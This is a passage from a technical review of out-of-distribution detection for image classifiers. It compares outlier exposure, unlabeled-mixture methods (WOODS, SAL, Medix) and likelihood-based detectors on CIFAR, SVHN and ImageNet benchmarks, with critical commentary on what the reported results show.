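Surrogates made by simply corrupting ID images don't work well as a replacement for collected ones. Besides the noise-distorted images that the network memorised, Bitterwolf and colleagues tried CIFAR-10 images with a tenth of their pixels altered. A binary classifier trained on these had an average AUROC of 0.588 across eight test sets, including a perfect score on uniform noise. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 0.471, slightly worse than guessing.

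A generative network can produce more plausible outliers. Lee and colleagues (2018) trained one alongside the classifier to make images near the edge of the known classes. Hendrycks and colleagues reran this method with one fixed setting for all test sets, where the original had been tuned for each, and then fine-tuned the resulting network with real surrogates:

| AUROC | Softmax baseline | Generated outliers | With OE added |
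|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.672 | 0.693 | 0.779 |

The generated images helped slightly, and the real ones helped much more. This comparison is from 2018 and used a generator that could not reliably produce even the 64-pixel images of Tiny ImageNet, so it is weak evidence of what a modern image generator could do.

Artificial outliers are more clearly useful when real ones are rare and subtle. Liznerski and colleagues point out that several strong methods for finding manufacturing defects train on synthetic defects. A synthetic scratch on an image of a screw is closer to a real defect than a photograph of a cat is. Corrupted ID images can also be used for tuning. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues included images with shuffled patches and averages of two images among their validation outliers for OE.

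### Softer labels for outliers

Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AOE* that OE discards useful information by setting the same target probability for every class on outliers. A school bus looks more like a truck than a cat, so a network trained to assign both classes equal probability has to suppress features it needs to recognise trucks.

Their method replaces the equal target with a softened copy of the network's own prediction,

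$$q_T(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(f(x)/T\big)$$

where the temperature $T$ is learned. If the logits for truck, dog and cat are 4, 1 and 0, the network's prediction is 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. At $T = 4$ the target becomes 0.54, 0.26 and 0.20, which is much less confident but keeps truck in the lead. At $T = 1$ the target equals the prediction, so the outlier would teach the network nothing, and as $T$ grows without limit the method turns into plain OE. Training chooses $T$ by minimising the sum of two differences, one between the target and equal probabilities and one between the prediction and the target. The first favours a high temperature and the second a low one. The detector doesn't use $T$ after training, so it costs no more to run than OE.

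Wan and colleagues support this with a bound on the gap between the average scores of ID and OOD inputs. It is an upper bound, so a lower value doesn't prove that the gap is smaller, and a gap between averages doesn't determine AUROC or FPR95 in any case. The experiments are better evidence. These are the reductions in FPR95 compared with plain OE, in percentage points:

| ID data | Near OOD | Far OOD |
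|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.40 | 2.51 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.64 | 9.11 |
| ImageNet-200 | 2.02 | 2.10 |

The gains are consistent but mostly modest. On CIFAR-100 they are smallest on near OOD, where outliers have close relatives among the known classes, although the motivating example might have suggested they would be largest there. Eight years after OE, changing the surrogates' labels still barely improved detection in the hardest of the CIFAR cases.

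### Chosen outliers and small images

Experiments with a known set of outliers are useful for finding out why one detector does better than another. If two detectors share a network, a training schedule and a set of surrogate outliers, but one accepts 20 percentage points more of the CIFAR-100 images as in-distribution, the difference must come from the loss or the score. These experiments are much less useful for predicting how a detector will perform in use, because the researchers choose both the surrogates and the test outliers.

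The choice of test sets can change which method ranks first. Three of the seven sets in the CIFAR-10 comparison contain classroom images or artificial noise, and nearly every method trained with surrogates makes almost no errors on them. Without these three sets, OE's mean FPR95 rises from 15.2 to 26.6, and that of the separate binary classifier rises from 23.5 to 41.1. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, the binary classifier does better than OE on the full average but much worse on near-OOD sets, so the ranking depends on how many near-OOD sets the researchers include.

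Shrinking a photograph to 32 × 32 pixels removes most of its detail, and the network may learn the resizing method. Surrogates still seem to help with larger images, though. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a classifier on nine groups of ImageNet animals and used the remaining ImageNet classes as surrogates. Mean FPR95 was 36.7 for the plain classifier, 4.3 for OE and 2.6 for the shared pair combined. But the test outliers were flowers, cars, aircraft and noise, which are easier to tell from the training animals than an unfamiliar animal would be, and the surrogates included cars and aircraft.

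Web photographs may be nearly useless as surrogates when the outliers are subtle. On MVTec-AD, a photograph dataset for detecting manufacturing defects, Liznerski and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.66 with the binary classifier and about 0.70 with the hypersphere classifier, and adding surrogates made little difference. A method built on a pretrained network reached about 0.99.

Most of these experiments also train their networks from scratch, which engineers now rarely need to do. Liznerski and colleagues tested CLIP, a network pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, on their one-class version of CIFAR-10. Given only the name of the ID class, CLIP reached an AUROC of 0.985, compared with 0.961 for a binary classifier trained with the full set of surrogates. Fine-tuning CLIP with surrogates raised its AUROC to 0.996. On handwritten digits, fine-tuning raised it from 0.590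 to 0.960, so the surrogates helped more where CLIP alone did poorly. However, CLIP's training data may well include the kinds of object used as outliers in these tests, and CLIP would not have that advantage in detecting a new disease.

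## Experiments with unlabeled mixtures

An unlabeled mixture contains the real outliers, which a collected set of surrogates may lack, but most of its images are usually ordinary. WOODS, SAL and Medix, which train on such mixtures, accept very few far OOD inputs when the test outliers come from the same dataset as the outliers in the mixture. Their results are much weaker when the test outliers come from a different dataset. In that case, with 100 known classes and a mixture that is one-tenth outliers, WOODS is only slightly better on average than a Mahalanobis detector, which needs no outliers.

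### How WOODS trains on a mixture

Katz-Samuels and colleagues start from a trained classifier and continue its training on pairs of batches, one with 128 labelled ID images and one with 128 wild images. The detector is the energy $E(x)$ of the classifier's logits, and training aims for negative energies on ID inputs and positive ones on outliers. With $\sigma$ as the sigmoid function and $w$ as a slope that the network learns, the problem is

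$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{wild}}\big[\sigma(-wE(x))\big]\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\sigma(wE(x))\big] \le \alpha\\
& \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \le \tau
\end{aligned}$$

The experiments use the objective and the two limits from the theory, with the energy as the detector's output. At $w = 1$, a wild image counts as 0.95 of an accepted image if its energy is −3 and as 0.05 if its energy is 3. The experiments set $\alpha$ to 0.05 and $\tau$ to twice the loss of the starting classifier.

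Without the limits, training would raise the energy of every wild image, including the ordinary ones. But an ordinary X-ray in the weekly batch looks like the X-rays in the archive, so raising its energy raises theirs too and soon breaks the limit $\alpha$. So the network can raise the energy only of images that don't resemble the archive without breaking the limit.

Plain gradient descent can't enforce limits, so WOODS turns each one into a penalty, using a technique called the augmented Lagrangian method. Let $u$ be the amount by which a loss exceeds its limit. The penalty is

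$$\psi = \begin{cases} \lambda u + \frac{\beta}{2}u^2 & \text{if } \beta u + \lambda \ge 0\\[2pt] -\frac{\lambda^2}{2\beta} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are weights that change during training. Suppose the detection loss on ID images is 0.15, so that $u = 0.10$, and the weights are $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 2$. The penalty is 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11. After each pass through the data, $\lambda$ rises in proportion to the violation, say to 1.1. If the violation exceeds a tolerance of 0.05, the algorithm also multiplies $\beta$ by a fixed factor such as 1.5, which makes it 3. The same violation would now cost 0.125. Once the loss is below its limit, $u$ is negative and $\lambda$ shrinks again. The engineers therefore choose the limits, which are fairly easy to interpret, and the algorithm finds the penalty weights.

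WOODS-alt, the variant with a separate detection output, computes that output by passing the classifier's features through a network with one hidden layer of 300 neurons. Training pushes the output above 1 on wild images and below −1 on ID images, with the same kind of limits as before.

### Results when the outliers stay the same

The main experiment used half of the CIFAR-100 training images as labelled ID data and the other half as the ordinary part of the mixture. Katz-Samuels and colleagues added outliers from one dataset at a time, with $\pi$ at 0.1, and tested on other images from that dataset. The five datasets were house numbers (SVHN), close-up photographs of textures, photographs of places (Places365), and cropped and shrunken versions of the scene collection LSUN. The table shows FPR95 in percent, with the classifier's accuracy on the right. OE and energy training used the same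 mixtures as WOODS and treated every wild image as an outlier.

| Detector | Mean | SVHN | LSUN, shrunk | LSUN, cropped | Textures | Places365 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 79.9 | 84.6 | 82.4 | 66.5 | 83.3 | 82.8 | 76.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 59.6 | 57.5 | 21.2 | 91.2 | 39.4 | 88.8 | 76.0 |
| Outlier Exposure | 18.9 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 27.9 | 60.2 | 71.7 |
| Energy training | 19.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 37.3 | 54.7 | 73.5 |
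| WOODS | 11.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 17.9 | 37.9 | 74.8 |
| WOODS-alt | 7.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.1 | 29.6 | 75.2 |

Even OE, which wrongly treats nine-tenths of the mixture as outliers, has a mean FPR95 less than a third of the Mahalanobis detector's. This agrees with the theory that contamination preserves the ranking of inputs but brings their scores closer together. House numbers look so unlike CIFAR images that they remain easy to separate. Photographs of places are harder, and WOODS improves most over OE on them.

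The wrong labels harm the classifier more. OE trains it to give uncertain predictions on thousands of ordinary images, and its accuracy falls from 76.0% to 71.7%. WOODS explicitly limits the classification loss, and accuracy falls by only about one percentage point. The differences are smaller with CIFAR-10 as ID data. OE has a mean FPR95 of 7.4 and WOODS 3.8, compared with 35.7 for the Mahalanobis detector. WOODS leaves the accuracy unchanged at 94.8%.

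### Results when the outliers change

In a harder test, Katz-Samuels and colleagues took the mixture's outliers from 300K Random Images, a subset of 80 Million Tiny Images, and tested on the same five datasets as before. They did not list detectors trained without outliers alongside these results, but the Mahalanobis detector and the plain energy score do not use the mixture, so their figures from the earlier test still apply. The table below therefore combines two of the paper's tables, with CIFAR-100 as ID data and $\pi$ at 0.1. The means for OE and WOODS are averages of the five published figures for each method.

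| Test outliers | Energy, no outliers | Mahalanobis, no outliers | OE, random images | WOODS, random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 85.8 | 57.5 | 79.6 | 71.7 |
| LSUN, shrunk | 79.5 | 21.2 | 76.9 | 59.3 |
| LSUN, cropped | 35.3 | 91.2 | 58.5 | 15.0 |
| Textures | 79.4 | 39.4 | 74.6 | 61.4 |
| Places365 | 80.6 | 88.8 | 78.5 | 64.2 |
| Mean | 72.1 | 59.6 | 73.6 | 54.3 |

OE is now slightly worse than the energy score of a classifier trained without outliers. WOODS still improves on that score for every test set, by 18 points on average, so it learns something useful from unrelated outliers.

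WOODS and the Mahalanobis detector are much closer in performance than their means suggest. The Mahalanobis detector is better on three of the five sets, by 14 to 38 points, and WOODS has the better mean largely because of the cropped LSUN images. Without that set, the Mahalanobis detector would have the better mean, 51.7 against 64.1 for WOODS. The Mahalanobis detector also accepts 91% of the cropped LSUN images but only 21% of the shrunken ones, although both come from the same collection, so its results evidently depend on how the images were prepared as well as on what they show. I would not choose between the two methods based on these averages.

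ASH, a 2023 detector that doesn't use outliers, does better than either. It removes most of the weaker activations in a late layer of the network before computing the score. Du and colleagues report a mean FPR95 of 42.8 for ASH on the same five sets. Their softmax baseline matches that of Katz-Samuels and colleagues exactly, which suggests the comparison is fair. ASH's advantage over WOODS comes from house numbers and textures, while WOODS does better on shrunken LSUN images and places.

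The results are quite different with only ten known classes. On CIFAR-10, WOODS trained on the same random images has a mean FPR95 of 9.6, compared with 17.9 for OE and 35.7 for the Mahalanobis detector. The Mahalanobis detector does better than WOODS only on textures (15.0 to 17.9). Random web images seem to be good enough substitutes for other outliers when the ID data cover few kinds of object.

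The change of outliers explains at most part of the difference between the two CIFAR-100 tests. On held-out images from 300K Random Images, which match the outliers in the mixture, WOODS still has an FPR95 of 55.5, nearly the same as its mean on the five unfamiliar datasets. Random web images are varied, and many probably resemble one of the 100 classes, so they are hard to detect even after training on others like them. The near-perfect results in the matched test come from mixtures with a single, fairly uniform kind of outlier.

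### The effect of the outlier fraction

The theory predicts that detection becomes harder as $\pi$ falls. These are the mean FPR95 values on the five unfamiliar datasets, with CIFAR-100 as ID data and random images in the mixture:

| $\pi$ | Outlier Exposure | Energy training | WOODS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 75.4 | 64.9 | 59.1 |
| 0.1 | 73.6 | 62.7 | 54.3 |
| 0.2 | 64.7 | 57.5 | 50.8 |
| 0.5 | 53.1 | 51.8 | 47.9 |
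| 1.0 | 45.0 | 46.9 | 46.6 |

All three methods get worse as the outliers become rarer, but WOODS loses 13 points over the whole range, while OE loses 30. When the mixture contains only outliers, OE is slightly ahead. The advantage of WOODS therefore comes from handling ordinary images in the mixture, and an engineer with a clean set of surrogates gains little or nothing by switching to it.

The Mahalanobis detector's mean is 59.6 for every mixture. WOODS only ties with it at $\pi = 0.05$, energy training first beats it at $\pi = 0.2$, and OE is worse at 0.2 but better at 0.5. ASH, at 42.8, beats WOODS, energy training and OE at every $\pi$, including 1.0.

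On CIFAR-10, WOODS has a mean of 12.5 at $\pi = 0.05$ and 5.0 at $\pi = 1$, while OE has means of 21.4 and 5.1. Even the worst WOODS result is far better than the Mahalanobis detector's.

### SAL: filtering by gradients

SAL, from Du and colleagues, tries to pick out the outliers before it trains on them. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled ID data and compute the average gradient of its loss over that data.
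2. Label each wild image with the classifier's own prediction, compute the gradient for that label, and subtract the ID average.
3. Find the direction $v$ along which these differences have the largest total squared length. In linear algebra this is the top singular vector of the matrix of differences.
4. Score each wild image by the squared length of its difference along $v$. Keep the image as a candidate outlier if it scores above a threshold that, for example, 95% of ID images fall below.
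5. Train a binary output to separate the ID data from the candidates, while continuing to train the classifier on its known classes.

Suppose there are only two weights and $v$ is (0.8, 0.6). An ordinary image with a difference of (0.2, −0.1) scores $(0.16 - 0.06)^2 = 0.01$, while an outlier with a difference of (3, 1) scores $(2.4 + 0.6)^2 = 9$. Ordinary images have small differences because the classifier already fits images like them, so the outliers largely determine the direction $v$. In practice, the gradients cover only the weights of the network's penultimate layer.

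The filter makes quite a few mistakes. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and textures as outliers, it kept 3.7% of the ordinary wild images as candidate outliers and discarded 30% of the textures. In a mixture of 900 ordinary images and 100 textures, the candidates would be about 33 ordinary images and 70 textures. But the classifier trained on such candidates accepted only 5.7% of new textures as ID, so it must have learned to recognise many textures of the kind the filter misses.

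Both steps are necessary for good results. When Du and colleagues used the filter's score as the detector, with no binary classifier, the mean FPR95 over the five CIFAR-100 tests rose from 1.9 to 33.6. It rose to 57.4 when they replaced the predicted labels with random ones, and to 23.8 when they replaced the filter with GradNorm, an existing score based on the length of a gradient.

In the matched test at $\pi = 0.1$, SAL accepts a mean of 1.9% of outliers, compared with 7.8% for WOODS-alt, which Du and colleagues list simply as WOODS, and 11.5% for WOODS itself. Nearly all of the gain over WOODS-alt is on photographs of places, where SAL accepts 3.5% and WOODS-alt 29.6%. SAL's accuracy on the known classes is 73.7%, lower than with either version of WOODS. It is also lower than the plain classifier's, which Du and colleagues attribute mainly to SAL having fewer labels, since they trained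 it on 25,000 labelled images and the detectors without wild data used all 50,000.

SAL's results depend very little on the outlier fraction when the outliers stay the same. The values below are means of the published figures, again with CIFAR-100 as ID data. The WOODS column uses WOODS-alt at $\pi = 0.1$, and probably in the other rows too.

| $\pi$ | Outlier Exposure | WOODS-alt | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|
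| 0.05 | 21.6 | 9.3 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 18.9 | 7.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 18.2 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 14.3 | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 7.1 | 3.6 | 1.8 |

SAL's advantage over WOODS is less clear when the test outliers differ from those in the unlabeled mixture. Du and colleagues repeated the random-images test on CIFAR-10 at $\pi = 0.1$. On the five unfamiliar datasets, SAL had a lower mean FPR95 than WOODS (7.5 against 9.6) but also a slightly lower mean AUROC (0.975 against 0.979). On new random images, which match the mixture, SAL had a much lower FPR95 (10.2 against 19.8).

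They did not repeat this test on CIFAR-100, where WOODS had performed poorly. Their test of changed outliers on CIFAR-100 used two versions of Tiny ImageNet, one with cropped images and one with shrunken images. With cropped images in the mixture, SAL accepted 43.1% of the shrunken ones. With shrunken images in the mixture, it accepted 19.3% of the cropped ones. Both results were much better than those of STEP and TSL, two other methods that use unlabeled data. Still, an FPR95 of 43.1% is high when the new outliers differ from those in the mixture mainly in being shrunken rather than cropped.

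### Near outliers in the mixture

The tests so far use outliers that differ greatly from the in-distribution data, so their results are a poor guide to how well a method would find a new pneumonia among chest X-rays. Du and colleagues also ran two near-OOD tests in which the unlabeled mixture contained the same kind of outlier as the test set.

| ID data | Outliers | WOODS, FPR95 | SAL, FPR95 | WOODS, AUROC | SAL, AUROC |
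|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 38.9 | 24.5 | 0.933 | 0.956 |
| 50 classes of CIFAR-100 | The other 50 classes | 41.3 | 29.7 | 0.897 | 0.931 |

In the like-for-like comparison by Bitterwolf and colleagues, a plain CIFAR-10 classifier accepted about 60% of CIFAR-100 images, and the best detector trained on Tiny Images accepted 24.2%. SAL gets almost the same result as that detector from a mixture in which only one image in ten is an outlier. The comparison is rough because the networks and training schedules differ, but it supports the main argument for wild data, which is that a small share of the right outliers can be as useful as a huge collection of approximate ones.

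The split of CIFAR-100 is the closest of these tests to the hospital's problem, because its ID images and outliers come from one source and differ only in what they show. In a batch of 1,000 X-rays with 100 cases of a new disease, a detector with SAL's FPR95 of 29.7 would flag about 70 of those cases and 45 ordinary X-rays. Specialists could use a detector that accurate, although real diseases may well be harder to tell apart than CIFAR-100's classes.

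### Medix: filtering by medians

*Medix* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025) keeps SAL's classifier training but changes the filter. Like SAL, it starts with the average gradient on labelled ID data. It then takes the median of the wild gradients separately for each weight and measures the distance between these medians and the ID averages. For each image in the mixture, the algorithm calculates how much removing it would shrink this distance. It removes the $k$ images with the largest effect, recalculates the medians, and repeats until no remaining image makes much difference. The removed images are the candidate outliers.

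In an example with one weight, the ID average gradient is 1 and five wild images have gradients of 0, 1, 2, 9 and 10. The median is 2, which is 1 away from the ID average. Removing either the 9 or the 10 lowers the median to 1.5 and halves the distance, while removing any of the three small values moves the median further away. Changing the 10 to 1,000 would not affect these medians, but it would greatly raise the mean. The filter is therefore robust to a few extreme gradients, but it ignores how extreme each one is. An image stands out when its gradients are on the side of the median away from the ID average for many weights at once.

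Abbas and colleagues tested Medix with matching outliers at $\pi = 0.5$, which is a far easier mixture than the 0.1 of the earlier papers. They compared it with WOODS but left SAL out of their tables. Their figures for OE and WOODS on CIFAR-100 are identical to those that Du and colleagues give for the same $\pi$, so we can put SAL's results next to them:

| Detector | Mean | SVHN | LSUN, shrunk | LSUN, cropped | Textures | Places365 |
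|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WOODS, as listed in both papers | 6.7 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 21.9 |
| Medix | 5.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| SAL | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 1.3 |

Medix is a little better than WOODS, and SAL is better than Medix on every set. On this evidence, Medix's median filter is not an improvement on SAL's older filter, although a proper test would run both in the same code.

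The filter matters, however. Abbas and colleagues also trained the same binary classifier on candidates selected by low softmax confidence. On CIFAR-100, this classifier accepted 35.4% of house numbers and 55.5% of textures. Many of the candidates were ordinary images, because low confidence does not reliably identify outliers.

Only one reported test uses outliers that differ from those in the mixture. Its ID data is CIFAR-100, the mixture contains random images, and the test outliers are house numbers. Medix had an FPR95 of 41.3, compared with 69.4 for WOODS and 68.8 for OE. Its AUROC was 0.873, compared with 0.868 for WOODS, a difference well within the reported error. One dataset is weak evidence, particularly this one, since ASH reaches an FPR95 of 21.4 and an AUROC of 0.943 on house numbers without using any outliers.

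They give no results for small $\pi$, and their theory guarantees little there. Their bound on the share of outliers that an ideal version of the filter misses includes the term $(1-\pi)/(2\pi)$, which is 4.5 at $\pi = 0.1$. A share cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when outliers make up more than a third of the mixture.

Medix has been less consistent against WOODS on larger networks. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, Medix accepted 4.1% of places and WOODS 47.9%. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes as ID data and full-size photographs, both methods detected nearly all house numbers, but WOODS did better on textures, accepting 5.4% to Medix's 7.5%. The ImageNet result is mainly evidence that training on mixtures can work on images larger than 32 × 32 pixels, at least when the training outliers match the test outliers. Medix took between 75 and 91 minutes to filter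 about 15,000 images on one data-centre GPU, which would be fast enough for a weekly review.

### How the mixtures were made and the methods tuned

Katz-Samuels and colleagues filled each of the 128 places in a training batch by drawing an outlier with probability $\pi$ and an ID image otherwise. Here $\pi$ sets how often outliers are drawn, whereas in a fixed hospital batch of 1,000 X-rays, a $\pi$ of 0.05 would mean 50 new cases. In the matched tests, the outliers came from a pool containing about half of the outlier dataset, and its size was the same for every $\pi$. At $\pi = 0.05$, one pass through the 25,000 ID images involves about 1,250 draws from the pool, and 100 passes involve 125,000. If the pool held 5,000 outliers, each would be drawn about 25 times.

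Lowering $\pi$ therefore makes outliers rarer within each batch but hardly reduces the number of different outliers the network trains on. The $1/\pi$ in the theory applies to samples of a fixed size, where lowering $\pi$ also reduces the number of outliers. Abbas and colleagues criticise WOODS and SAL for relying on a fixed ratio within each batch, and mix their own data across the whole dataset instead. But they use far more outliers than a hospital would have, and the robustness of SAL at $\pi = 0.05$ may not carry over to a detector trained with 50 examples of a new disease.

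The tuning also used information that a hospital lacks. Katz-Samuels and colleagues chose the settings of WOODS, OE and energy training on a validation set with known outliers from the same source as those in the mixture. They have a method for choosing settings from wild data alone, but the published results don't rely on it. Abbas and colleagues chose $k$, the number of images removed per round (4,000 to 20,000), and the stopping rule to maximise detection performance. Because each round removes so many images, $k$ largely determines how many candidates the filter returns, so tuning it is close to supplying the outlier fraction. Reducing $k$ from 20,000 to 10,000 raised the FPR95 on house numbers only from 0.16 to 0.68, but house numbers are among the easiest outliers in these tests.

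## Experiments against density-based detectors

Density-based detectors need neither surrogates nor a wild batch. But on images, the density from a generative model is one of the weakest scores in published tests. A model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles can assign higher density to images of house numbers than to those photographs. Density in a classifier's feature space works much better. It detects far OOD inputs less well than a classifier trained on surrogates, and both perform about equally poorly on near OOD inputs when there are 100 known classes.

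### How a generative model yields a likelihood

A generative model learns to produce new images like those in its training set. Many such models can also calculate a probability density for any image, which researchers usually call its likelihood. The calculation is easiest to follow for a flow, an invertible network $f$ that turns an image $x$ into an equally long list of numbers $z = f(x)$. Training makes these numbers follow a simple distribution $p_z$, usually a Gaussian. The density of the image is then

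$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The determinant measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. For example, if $x$ is a single number, $f$ doubles it, and $p_z$ is a standard Gaussian, the density at $x = 0.5$ is 0.242 × 2 = 0.484.

Other models obtain likelihoods in different ways. PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the earlier ones and adds up the log-probabilities. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses the image into a short code and gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood. A diffusion model turns noise into an image in many small steps. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains how to treat these steps as a continuous flow and calculate the density with a similar formula.

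### House numbers more likely than the training data

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a flow model, on CIFAR-10 and measured likelihoods in bits per dimension, where lower values mean higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464, and house numbers from SVHN averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference totals about 3,300 bits. The model therefore assigns a typical house number a density around $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical new CIFAR-10 image.

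A flow trained on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) also gave higher likelihoods to MNIST's handwritten digits (1.833 bits per dimension on average) than to new pictures of clothing (2.958). House numbers had higher likelihoods than the ID data under flows trained on faces and on ImageNet, and PixelCNN and VAE models failed in the same way. Stopping the training early would not have helped, because the likelihoods of house numbers were higher throughout. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows did not help either.

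The failure occurs in only one direction, since a flow trained on house numbers does not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood than house numbers. Images of a single colour received the highest likelihoods of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model. A hospital that screened its X-rays this way might find that a blank exposure was rated more typical than any patient's X-ray.

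### Competing explanations

Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that outliers can receive higher likelihoods because they have lower variance. If a model fits a standard Gaussian to ID data with mean 0 and variance 1, the average log-density of any data with mean 0 and variance $v$ is $-v/2$ plus a constant. Ignoring the constant, outliers with a variance of 0.5 average −0.25, while the ID data average −0.5. The house-number images in SVHN have roughly the same mean pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less in every colour channel. For a flow that stretches space equally everywhere, an approximation around the shared mean predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, whatever the network's weights. The approximation is crude, but it correctly predicted that moving pixels towards grey, which reduces their variance, would raise the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images.

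Low-level image statistics also seem to matter. Kamkari et al. report that Kirichenko et al. (2020) and Schirrmeister et al. (2020) showed that common flow designs concentrate on fine local detail and correlations between neighbouring pixels. Images of house numbers share many of these patterns with photographs, so a flow that has learned the patterns from photographs will also detect them in house numbers.

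Another hypothesis uses typical sets. In high dimensions, samples can almost never fall where density is highest. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the origin, but the squared distance of its samples from the origin averages 3,072 and rarely differs from that by more than a few hundred. Under this hypothesis, a detector should flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. That would catch the constant-colour images and most house numbers, but it would do little for outliers with ordinary likelihoods. CIFAR-100 images appear to have ordinary likelihoods under a CIFAR-10 model, since likelihood separates the two sets hardly better than chance.

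Le Lan and Dinh (2021) attribute the failure to the choice of representation, because describing the same inputs differently changes their density rankings. In the flow experiments, for example, house numbers score slightly lower than CIFAR-10 images on the formula's first term, the density of $z$, as they should, but the stretching term reverses the order. Measuring density in the space of $z$ does not always solve the problem, though. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a flow whose stretching term is the same for every image, so that both spaces give the same ranking, and house numbers still scored higher than CIFAR-10 images.

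Kamkari and colleagues object that the typical-set and representation arguments assume that ID data and outliers overlap. It is very plausible that no image is both a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number. The true CIFAR-10 density would then be zero for house numbers in any representation, and a perfect model would flag all of them. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) accordingly attribute the failure to model error.

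Such an error can be almost free in training. Suppose a model moves a thousandth of its total probability from photographs to house numbers. Its loss on photographs rises by about 0.0014 bits per image, out of roughly 10,600. Kamkari and colleagues show how so little probability can still produce a very high density. They imagine a model with two clusters in three dimensions. The ID cluster is flat, with a spread of $\sigma$ in two directions and a tiny spread $\varepsilon$ in the third. The outlier cluster is a thin thread, with a spread of $\sigma$ in only one direction, and holds a share $\delta$ of the probability. The ratio of the densities at the two centres is

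$$\frac{p(\text{outlier centre})}{p(\text{ID centre})} = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $\delta = 0.001$, only one sample in a thousand comes from the thread, but the thread's centre is ten times as dense as the ID centre because that thousandth of the probability occupies a ten-thousandth of the volume.

This account also explains why the failure occurs with simpler images and not with more complex ones. Simple images vary in fewer ways, so they occupy a region of lower local dimension, and a model can give them high density while assigning them little total probability. High density over a more complex set of images would require a lot of total probability, and the model would then generate such images, which it doesn't.

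The explanations based on model error and on local dimension both require the model to place density where there should be none, but they differ on whether a better fit would help. Kamkari and colleagues found that a flow trained on Fashion-MNIST assigns its own generated samples a lower likelihood than MNIST digits. If we took those samples as the in-distribution data, the model would fit them perfectly by definition, yet it would still assign the digits a higher likelihood. I think this is a strong reason to doubt that better training alone would solve the problem.

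### Repairing the likelihood

The likelihood ratio of Ren and colleagues (2019) is an image's log-likelihood under the main model minus its log-likelihood under a second, "background" model. The background model trains on ID images with some pixels randomly changed, so it learns local texture but little about what the images show. Subtracting its log-likelihood should therefore cancel the low-level statistics. In an invented example, a photograph has a log-likelihood of −10,600 bits under the main model and −11,200 under the background model, while a house number has −7,300 and −7,400. The house number has the higher likelihood under the main model, but the photograph has the higher score, 600 compared with 100.

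Serrà and colleagues (2020) correct the likelihood according to how well an image-compression algorithm compresses the image. Kamkari and colleagues propose a detector that accepts an input only if it passes two thresholds, one for likelihood and one for local dimension. For a flow, they estimate the dimension by counting the directions in which the model stretches space by more than a small cutoff, which they set using only in-distribution data.

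They tested all these scores on the same trained models. Each column gives the ID data first and the outliers second, and the figures are AUROCs.

| Score | Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CelebA | SVHN, CIFAR-10 | SVHN, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow: likelihood | 0.073 | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Flow: likelihood ratio | 0.666 | 0.299 | 0.396 | 0.302 | 0.099 |
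| Flow: complexity correction | 0.939 | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.771 | 0.639 |
| Flow: likelihood and dimension | 0.951 | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Diffusion: likelihood | 0.240 | 0.064 | 0.360 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Diffusion: likelihood and dimension | 0.912 | 0.944 | 0.648 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

Replacing the flow with a diffusion model barely changes the AUROC on house numbers, from 0.063 to 0.064. The likelihood ratio and the complexity correction both raise the AUROC on house numbers but worsen detection in the easy direction, where the plain likelihood was nearly perfect. Kamkari and colleagues suspect that earlier papers missed this because they left out the easy cases. Worse detection in the easy direction is a serious drawback for a hospital, which can't know whether its next unfamiliar images will be simpler or more complex than those in the archive.

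The two-threshold detector avoids that trade-off, but its AUROC is not quite comparable with the others. Only one setting of a single threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, but many pairs of thresholds do. The reported curve uses the pair that catches the most test outliers, which nobody could choose without a sample of those outliers. All the outliers in the table are also far OOD, so these results don't show whether the detectors would catch a new disease among familiar ones.

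One of the results reported for the likelihood ratio also failed to replicate. Ren and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.931 for separating CIFAR-10 images from photos of house numbers, but Bitterwolf and colleagues obtained 0.126 when they ran the published code with the published settings.

### Binary classifiers given the same data

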